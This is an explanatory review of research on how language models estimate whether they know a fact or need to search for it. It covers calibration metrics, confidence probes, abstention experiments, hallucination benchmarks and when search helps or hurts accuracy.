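# Can language models tell what they know from what they could look up?

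## What is the difference between knowing a fact and being able to look it up?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions on a vast body of text. In the process, the weights come to store many facts, so even a model with no connection to the outside world can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

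Most chatbots now have a second source of facts, a search tool. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages or snippets, and software places that text in the prompt, which is everything the model reads before it answers. A search agent is a model that decides when to search, reads the results and may search again. It can answer each factual question from its weights or search, and to choose well it must estimate both whether it already knows the answer and whether a search would find it. A search won't find many of the things a model doesn't know, and searching makes its answers worse on some things it knows well. People tend to confuse the two estimates because they usually look something up when they don't know it.

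### Memory inside and outside the model

The standard vocabulary comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues' *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They connected BART, a language model with 400 million weights, to a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of about a hundred words each. For each question, a second program, the retriever, selected a handful of passages close in meaning to the question, and BART wrote its answer from the question and those passages. Lewis and colleagues called the weights, or parameters, the parametric memory and the collection of passages the non-parametric memory. Such a collection is usually called an index.

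Parametric memory is what a model can produce from its weights alone, with no document or tool. Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model, either from the web or from a fixed collection, and adding it to the prompt. Lewis and colleagues showed that switching to a newer index of that text changes what the system can answer without retraining, so the weights stay the same. The two sources can also mix within a single answer. On one set of test questions, when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time, whereas a program that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero.

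The word "retrieval" is ambiguous in this literature. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses "parametric knowledge retrieval" for answering trivia questions from the weights, without any documents. A "retrievable" fact can therefore be one the model can recall from its weights or one it could find on a web page, and readers have to check which meaning applies. "Recall" is a safer word for answering from the weights.

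### Recalled, half-recalled, in the prompt, or out on the web

Suppose someone asks a model which well-known band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The answer is Oasis. The model may answer correctly at once, only after reasoning (writing intermediate text before the answer), or in only three of eight attempts. The name may also be in the prompt already, so that the model only has to read it, or on a page that a search would return.

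The Oasis question comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tries to separate facts a model lacks from facts it holds but cannot reach. The researchers drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models. To test whether the weights held a fact, they gave the model the original article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the fact. To test whether the model could use the fact, they asked about it in two wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis first play, and who first played at the Boardwalk) and collected eight responses to each question. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it was right more often than wrong on all four questions.

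GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro held 95 to 98% of the facts by the first test. Without reasoning, they failed the second test on between a quarter and a third of those facts, and with reasoning they still failed on 11 to 12%. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro held 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% for the most-viewed fifth. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) reports a similar result from giving models many attempts at each question. With reasoning, the models produced correct answers that they effectively could not produce without it, however many times they tried.

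The 95% figure does not necessarily apply to facts in general, because Wikipedia is a favoured source of training text and Calderon and colleagues kept only facts that do not change with time. Still, the result shows that knowing a fact is not all-or-nothing for a model. A wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing, and a model that cannot answer at once can think for longer instead of searching. *Fast, Slow, and Tool-augmented Thinking for LLMs* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies these options using one boundary between fast and slow thinking and another between internal and external knowledge.

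A fact can be worth looking up even when it is already in a model's weights. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly which documents each one had seen. They then let the models retrieve either from new documents or from documents in their training data. Retrieving from the training documents gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of retrieving from new ones. Apparently, much of the value of retrieval comes from putting a half-remembered fact where the model can read it. The largest model had only 3 billion weights, so the percentages may not hold for frontier systems.

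### Four cases, and a fifth that looks like the first

A fact falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the model knows it and whether a search would find it. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a training method around these cases in *Divide-Then-Align*.

| | A search would find the answer | A search would not find it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows** | "What is the capital of France?" Answer from memory. | "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?", where the tool covers only a company's expense rules. Answer from memory and ignore the results. |
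| **The model does not know** | "What is a CDA01-K12?" (A sensor for electricity meters.) Search. | "What did Shakespeare eat on his tenth birthday?" Say that the answer is not known. |

A fact can be known, findable, both or neither, and all four cases are common. Sun and colleagues sorted 11,108 trivia questions for LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model from Meta. They counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly often enough over repeated attempts without any documents, and as findable if the top three passages retrieved from Wikipedia contained the answer. Of the questions, 33% were both known and findable, 18% were only known, 25% were only findable, and 24% were neither. A better search engine would make many more of them findable, because whether a fact can be found depends on the search tool.

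For the last group, they trained the model to reply "I don't know" and even trained it against giving the correct answer, because they reasoned that rewarding unsupported correct answers would encourage speculation. That choice is debatable, but it shows they wanted the model to be honest about its evidence as well as score highly.

Sun and colleagues drew their grid after retrieving the passages, but a search agent has to decide whether to search before it sees any. At that point it may be unable to tell the two cells in the bottom row apart, since its memory offers nothing useful in either. The cells differ in what the index contains. The question may hint at that (a catalogue number suggests that a catalogue exists), but the model's awareness that it doesn't know the answer doesn't help.

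Facts that have changed since training cause a different problem. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with dated records of who held which post. Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training data ended in September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was governor when the data ended, but Josh Shapiro had replaced him by 2024. The model also named Thomas Tuchel as coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The right answer was Luis Enrique, and Tuchel had left before the training data ended. Both names were once correct, and the model can produce them as fluently as it produces "Paris". These questions therefore belong at the bottom left of the grid, where the model should search, even though they look like ones from the top left.

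A model can still favor an outdated fact even when the newer one is in its weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) measures how often models score the outdated holder of a post above the current one, and it separately counts the cases where the model has passed a test showing that it can recover the relevant knowledge.

### Need and utility

Judging whether a search was a good idea requires knowing how the model would have done without it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore run the same model on the same question twice, once with no tool and once with a forced search. They say a model *needs* the tool on a question if its answer without the tool falls below an acceptable standard. They define the *utility* of the search as the score with the tool minus the score without it, which can be negative.

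They asked models, for instance, to write a paragraph on "Sky Blue". Without a search, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, described the colour, and every claim was found to be accurate, for a factuality score of 1. When the model was forced to search, it retrieved pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. It then wrote about football, and its score fell to 0.58. The model didn't need to search, and the utility of searching, measured as the change in score, was −0.42.

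Across 500 such topics, GPT-OSS-120B needed help on 350. Searching moved the answer into a higher band of factuality on 154 of those, fewer than half. On the other 150 topics, where the model had done well alone, searching made 48 answers worse. Need is therefore a poor proxy for utility, but it is much easier to estimate because it depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool will return and how the model will use it.

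Whether a question requires a tool depends on the model, so one label per question can't cover all models. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) have each model try every question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count the tool as necessary if any attempt fails. On one set of 4,000 arithmetic problems, where the tool was a calculator, the stronger of two Qwen models needed it for 14% of the problems and a small Llama model for 52%.

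Marking a model as needing help after one failure in ten attempts is a strict test. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt gets all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so it would usually fail this test. Calderon and colleagues' majority rule would usually pass the same model on the same question. Cheng and colleagues defend the strictness because a deployed model has to be reliable. That is fair, but it means that rates of need from different papers can't be compared without checking the threshold each paper used. The same is true of rates of over-search (searching when it brings no gain) and under-search (answering from memory when a search was needed), since both depend on the threshold.

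*ToolGate* (2026) points out that an agent at work reveals only one of two outcomes, the one with the tool call or the one without. A researcher who runs both still sees only one sample of each. On the topics that Wu and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 with it, so search seems to make almost no difference. Yet picking the better of the two answers for each topic gives 0.94. Some of that gain reflects the benefit of choosing correctly when to search. Some is probably luck, because the model's answers vary from run to run and taking the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result. Researchers can address this by running both conditions several times. For the birthplace of the poet Leonard Nathan, *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) recorded a correct answer in one of four runs without search and in all four with it.

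### When a search pays

Over repeated runs, the definitions become probabilities. Let p0 be the chance that the model is right without the search, and p1 the chance that it is right with it. The utility of the search is p1 − p0. Since p1 cannot exceed 1, utility cannot exceed 1 − p0, the model's chance of being wrong on its own. A model that is right 90% of the time without the search can therefore gain at most 10 percentage points from any tool. The actual gain can be smaller, because the model may still be wrong with the search.

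A search also costs time and money, and so the decision rule is to search when

p1 − p0 > c,

where c is the cost of the search as a fraction of what a correct answer is worth. The idea is older than language models; *ToolGate* traces it to Howard's work of 1966 on the value of information. Ning and colleagues show how to put a number on c. Suppose that a million tokens (the word-pieces by which providers bill) cost $1 and that one more correct answer is worth 20 cents. Every thousand tokens then costs 0.005 of a correct answer. On 400 of their questions, permission to search raised the success rate from 69.4% to 73.6% and the average use of tokens from 1,069 to 6,829. The additional tokens cost about 0.029 and the gain is about 0.042, so searching every time just about pays. Double the price of tokens and it does not.

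That is an average, and averages are not much help to an agent with one question in front of it. On a larger set of questions from the same benchmark the gain had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Three invented questions show the range, with c at 0.05:

| p0 | p1 | Most a search could add (1 − p0) | What it adds (p1 − p0) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.30 | Search |
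| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.80 | +0.02 | Do not search |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.05 | Do not search |

Suppose the search finds the answer with probability f, and the model always reads a found answer correctly. Suppose also that when the search fails, the model answers from memory and is right with probability m. Then p1 = f + (1 − f)m.

In the first row, the search has a 75% chance of finding the answer. If it fails, the model still has its original 60% chance of being right, so searching raises its overall chance to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. The search is well worth running because the model is fairly unsure and the answer can probably be found.

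In the second row, the model is far less sure and the ceiling is twice as high. But the fact might be in a parish register that hardly anyone has put online, so that a search has only one chance in forty of finding it. Searching would then raise the chance of a correct answer only from 0.2 to 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.2 = 0.22. A model that searched because it probably didn't know the fact would waste money, even if it had judged its own ignorance accurately, because it also needed to estimate how likely the index was to contain the fact.

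The third row is a "Sky Blue" question, which the model would answer correctly 90% of the time without searching. A search finds the answer half the time and otherwise returns something misleading, in which case the model is right only 70% of the time. Searching therefore lowers its overall accuracy to 85% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85), so it would be a mistake even if it were free.

### Scoring a model's confidence

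A model can only estimate p0 and p1. Several measures assess different aspects of how good these estimates are, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose a model answers ten questions from memory and gives its confidence in each answer. It is 90% confident in each of five answers, and four of them are right. It is 60% confident in each of the other five, and two of them are right.

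*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This model is overconfident because it was right on only 80% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence, and 40% of those it gave with 60% confidence. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. It is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every group. Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.15.

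The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers add up to 2.25, for a score of 0.225.

*AUROC* depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

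A second model gets the same six questions right but gives a confidence of 60% every time. Its ECE is zero, since 60% of its answers are right. Its AUROC is 0.5, since its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, and its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. The first model's confidence scores help identify which questions to look up, even though they are badly calibrated, while the second model's perfectly calibrated scores don't.

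*Abstention* means saying that one does not know or has found no answer, instead of answering. Suppose the first model abstains whenever its confidence is 60%. It gives up two right answers to avoid three wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above one half. Sun and colleagues score abstention by precision and recall. Precision is the share of abstentions that fell on questions that could be answered neither from the model's own knowledge nor from the passages. Recall is the share of such questions on which the model abstained. If the four wrong answers mark exactly those questions, the model's precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4.

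All these scores can apply to p0, p1, or the difference between them. Most work on confidence has been about p0, whether the answer in hand is right, and even for answers from memory, it leaves gaps. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether existing detectors of wrong or uncertain answers could pick out facts that had changed since training. Across six models, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56, hardly better than chance.

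## How well do models judge what is in their own memory?

Much of the research on p0, a model's chance of being right without a search, builds on work at the AI company Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two kinds of estimate. The first, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "True" when it judges an answer it has written. Answers that scored above 50% were right substantially more often than the model's answers overall. The second, P(IK), for "I know", is the model's prediction, from the question alone, of whether it can answer. P(IK) is more useful to a search agent because it is available before the model writes anything.

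### Training a model to predict its own success

To produce training data for P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, they put the question into the data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output that produces one number at the end of the question, and trained the whole model to predict the labels. The best prediction for that question is 20/30, or 67%, so the model learns to estimate its success rate.

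On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the largest model (52 billion weights) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Kadavath and colleagues then tested it on other tasks and trained a second version on four tasks together.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
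| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ranking carried over partly to new tasks, but the calibration mostly did not. Models trained only on trivia were usually underconfident on other tasks, and they gave low scores to everything on the story passages.

A model could also get a good AUROC by recognising which questions are hard for everyone, which is not self-knowledge. To check, the researchers compared two models of the same design, trained on different text, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 46% to the questions that only it could answer and 41% to those that only model B could answer. Model B averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on model A's. The score therefore reflects some self-knowledge, but this adds only about 6 percentage points. Most of the rest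 could reflect general difficulty.

### Knowing or having access?

One test question asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knew the answer, was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, even though the training had used only questions without added material. Articles also raised the score on average across TriviaQA, and short ones raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. On maths problems, part of a correct solution raised the score, part of an incorrect solution raised it less, and a hint from a different problem lowered it.

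The name "I know" is therefore a little misleading. P(IK) estimates the chance of success given everything in the prompt, whether the answer would come from the model's weights or from text in the prompt. When the prompt contains only the question, P(IK) estimates p0. When the article is added, it estimates how well the model would do once a search had returned that article. Neither estimate covers how likely a search is to return it.

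P(IK) can also be high without any knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

### Reading an estimate without training

Training P(IK) takes thousands of graded questions and access to the weights. Other ways to get an estimate need fewer resources. One is P(True). Another is to ask the model how confident it is. A third is to look at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, on the theory that a model unsure of a name will spread its probability over several. A fourth is to sample many answers and see whether they agree.

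All of these normally require an answer first. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that a score attached to a finished answer does little to help an agent decide what to do next. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) tried to get an estimate before the model writes any tokens in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They prompt the model to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer the question accurately, but don't let it reply. They compute how strongly its activations (the numbers it calculates on the way to an output) favour "Yes" at every layer and at the last few positions in the text. Their estimate, called Internal Confidence, is an average of these results that gives the most weight to the final layer and position.

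They compared it with the other methods on school maths problems, using a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. These are some of the results:

| Method | What it uses | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | Probability of the whole answer | 0.685 | 25.1 |
| Internal Confidence | "Yes" before answering | 0.668 | 0.3 |
| Perplexity | Average probability per token | 0.655 | 9.8 |
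| P(True) | "True" after answering | 0.652 | 22.3 |
| Lexical similarity | Shared wording among sampled answers | 0.624 | 170.3 |
| Semantic entropy | Shared meaning among sampled answers | 0.600 | 151.8 |

Chen and colleagues describe their method as the most accurate, but by their own figures, using the probability of the whole answer was slightly more accurate. Their method's speed is more impressive than its accuracy. None of the methods does much better than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5.

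On TriviaQA, Internal Confidence scored between 0.65 and 0.72 on three models, well below the trained P(IK)'s 0.864. The comparison is loose because Kadavath and colleagues used a much larger model and a different test of success, but training probably explains part of the gap.

On the trivia questions, the method that ranked questions better was less well calibrated. With the Qwen model, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.265, while a plain average of the same "Yes" probabilities had an AUROC of 0.67 and an ECE of only 0.035. Internal Confidence is therefore the better guide to which questions to look up, but the plain average gives a better value of p0 to weigh against the cost of a search.

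Stated confidence has performed poorly on factual questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had models rate candidate answers on scales of 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, but all three did so badly that the researchers used P(True) instead. Token probabilities can perform much better than in the table above when the question format is easy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on four-option multiple-choice questions. Its raw probabilities were much too extreme, and the researchers had to divide the underlying scores by 4.1 to bring the ECE down to 0.046, which left the ranking unchanged.

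### When a name is familiar

These estimates may depend on features inside the model that respond to familiar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such features in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got everything wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many components of which only a few are active at once, to look for components that were active for only one group.

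Some components worked across all four types. In the smaller model, one was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another was active for the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The components also affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name component to the activations, the chat version of the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the component, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name component reduced refusals slightly. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when they added the known-name component.

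The additions were about twice as large as the activations, so they show what the components can do at high strength. The removal is better evidence that the model normally uses the unknown-name component. The component also has a plausible mechanism. When the model answers a question about a player, parts of it called attention heads copy facts from the name's position to the position where the answer begins. The unknown-name component makes those heads attend less to the name.

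However, a model may recognise a player's name and know the team but not the birthplace. Ferrando and colleagues left out entities when a model's answers about them fell between their two groups, so they did not test the cases where familiarity would be most misleading. If the known-name signal suppresses refusal in those cases, as it did for Wilson Brown, the model will give a birthplace even though it doesn't know it. A search agent that relied on such a signal would tend to search too little for obscure facts about famous people and things.

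### Does confidence control whether a model answers?

An accurate estimate is useful only if the model acts on it. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether low confidence causes models to abstain from answering. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and converted them to multiple choice. They tested mainly GPT-4o and repeated the tests on three open models.

In the first phase, the model picked one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, then separately asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time.

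In the second phase, GPT-4o was given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which it chose 56.6% of the time. The researchers tried to predict these abstentions from the confidence recorded in the first phase, the question's difficulty, its wording, and how well it matched text that a retriever could find. Confidence was the best predictor. Its standardised effect, which puts all the predictors on one scale, was 0.99, about ten times that of any other. A 10-point increase in confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely, and at 77% confidence GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

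Confidence was the best predictor of abstention, but by a standard measure of fit, it alone accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Because confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, a strict cut-off should have removed most of the errors while leaving just as many questions answered. The prompt may partly explain the gap, because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. The model's abstentions may therefore reflect doubt about the options rather than about its memory.

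The third phase tested whether changing a model's confidence changes how often it abstains. The researchers used Google's Gemma 3 27B because they needed access to the activations. They averaged the activations on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence questions, and used the difference to push the model towards higher or lower confidence on 500 other questions. The pushes were small, at most 6% of the size of the activations. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical breakdown, the researchers attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how confidence translated into abstaining.

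The pushes clearly control abstention, but it is less clear that they do so by changing the model's confidence in its knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option, so the difference between the two averages may contain the choice to abstain. Their measure of the change in confidence also includes the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome the measure is supposed to explain.

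The last phase comes closest to a decision about search. The researchers told the model to answer if its confidence was above a given threshold, and otherwise to pass the question to an all-knowing model, in effect a search tool that never fails. GPT-4o's confidence and the threshold affected its choices about equally (standardised effects of 1.09 and 1.03), but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold only 46%, it still handed over half the questions. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that worked best. They also left out a Llama model that had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore apply to models and prompts that produce abstention.

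Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. So the models seem to act partly on a self-assessment that is not very accurate. For Gemma, even token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.62. Kumaran and colleagues could control Gemma's abstentions by raising or lowering its confidence, but that confidence was barely related to whether it knew the answer.

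### Facts that are stored but don't come out

All of this assumes that there is a definite answer to whether a model knows something. Calderon and colleagues' finding that frontier models store facts they cannot recall makes that doubtful, and Gekhman and colleagues' definition of knowledge adds to the doubt. For a given question, they score a set of right and wrong answers by some method and define the model's knowledge as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

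One of the researchers' questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked the right answer above the wrong one in three of them, and P(True) did so in five. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations for other questions, did so in all eight.

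Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the sampled answers, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

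Whether this counts as knowing depends partly on the definition. The probe had not learned these facts during its own training, so the information must have come from the model. But recognising a name is easier than producing it, and the hidden knowledge was of little use in practice. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the right answer, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

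Larger models can also recognise facts that they fail to recall. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when questions followed the order of the source text, and 74% when they reversed it. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models. When reasoning models worked through a question before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they had not stored.

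The decision to search should depend on whether the model will get the answer right in the way it is about to answer, with whatever time it has for reasoning. By that test, Gemma does not know who makes the Volvo B58. Its p0 is close to zero, and a search is likely to help, because a model that can tell the right name from the wrong ones will probably pick it out on a page. That would also help explain why Singh and colleagues' models gained so much from retrieving documents they had already trained on. An agent that used a probe for stored facts to decide when to search would skip these useful searches.

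### Current scores without search

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test that measures recall and restraint together. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. If c answers are right and i are wrong out of N questions, the score is

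100 × (c − i) / N.

Abstentions and partly right answers count as zero. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus, at 39% against 36%, but its hallucination rate was 81%.

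Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led another edition of the leaderboard with 44, possibly on the older questions.

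The top scorers behave quite differently, with Fable 5.1 recalling more and Gemini 4 Carbon better at declining to answer when it would be wrong. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Since its score is 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or got partly right only about 10%, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and score of 54 imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or got partly right the other 37%. Earlier models show the same pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the earlier Fable 5's score to high accuracy rather than few hallucinations, and on an older Artificial Analysis leaderboard GPT-5.5 was right 57% of the time but scored only 20.

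A model with a high hallucination rate can still have well-calibrated confidence, because this scoring favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may work well with tools, because they can send the right questions to the tool. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. If an agent searched whenever its model declined to answer, it would still give wrong, unchecked answers to about 5% of these questions with Carbon and about 22% with Fable 5.1.

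## Do models search when they need to?

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) points out that most tests of tool use reward a model for calling a tool successfully and rarely check whether it avoids unnecessary calls. Wu and colleagues, whose "Sky Blue" example showed a search making an answer worse, tested both. They ran seven models on six tasks, three where the tool was web search and three where it was a calculator. Each model did every task with no tool, with a forced tool call, and with the tool optional.

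The main search task asks for a paragraph on each of 500 names from real ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of the names have no Wikipedia page. The second task has 500 questions from the same conversations, such as how Walmart's retirement plan works. The third has 314 short factual questions, such as where the singer Usher was born. The search tool returned up to five Google results, each with a title, a snippet and a link. GPT-4o scored the paragraphs by splitting them into separate claims and checking each one on the web. The score is the share of claims it judged correct.

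### Letting the model choose

These are the results for the 500 names. The fifth column, calculated from the others, is the average score a model would get if it ran the same number of searches but picked the names at random.

| Model | No search | Forced search | Own choice (share searched) | Random choice at the same rate | Better of the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
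| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was selective. Those two rates are uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper reports 172 searches out of 500 for Mistral and 340 for Llama. GPT-OSS selected which names to search for, and did so much better than chance. It searched for 30% of the names and gained 0.11 of the 0.15 that searching for all of them would have added. GPT-5.5 searched about as often but did no better than random selection would have.

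GPT-5.5 chose better on the short factual questions. It scored 0.65 without search and 0.57 with forced search. When it could choose, it searched on about half the questions and scored 0.66. On the questions from real users, GPT-OSS scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 with forced search and 0.57 when it could choose. So models that choose when to search can score higher than they would by always or never searching, though they don't do so consistently.

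The calculator is never wrong and using it carries no penalty, so a model that can use it properly loses nothing by using it every time. Llama couldn't use it properly. It solved 18% of a set of word problems with large numbers on its own and 2% when forced to use the calculator. Given the choice, it used the calculator on 97% of the problems and again solved 2%.

Putting a price on searches didn't make the open models much more selective. The researchers gave them an imaginary $10,000 budget, a price per search and a running count of the searches they could still afford. Most searched less as the price rose, but they still tended to overspend. When they had to work out the remaining number themselves, none kept their searching under control.

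### Why the hindsight score is out of reach

The last column of the table is a hindsight score. Wu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound because it depends on both outcomes, and a model has to decide before either is available. GPT-5.5 achieved 0.85 against a hindsight score of 0.94, so 0.09 is the most it could have gained by deciding better.

Luck inflates the hindsight score too, possibly by a lot. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. GPT-5.5's scores average 0.855 over the two conditions, so a hindsight score of 0.94 means that its two answers differed by 0.17 on average. If searching had no effect and GPT-5.5's paragraphs varied in quality by chance, with the same average gap, the hindsight score would still be 0.94, but no policy for choosing when to search could raise the average score.

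The truth is probably in between. GPT-5.5 chose its words with some randomness, which OpenAI's interface didn't let the researchers turn off. The open models ran without randomness, so luck probably explains less of their gaps. A fairer target would be the best score a policy could reach using only the information available before searching.

### When searching makes a good answer worse

Forcing GPT-OSS to search left 58% of the 500 answers in the same factuality band. It improved 44% of those that needed improvement and worsened 32% of those that were already good.

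Both percentages probably overstate the effect of searching. The "already good" answers scored above 0.9 without a search, and some of them will have scored well by luck. Even without searching, a second attempt at those questions would tend to score lower, and a second attempt at the questions with poor answers would tend to score higher. The study didn't repeat the no-search run, so it can't show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

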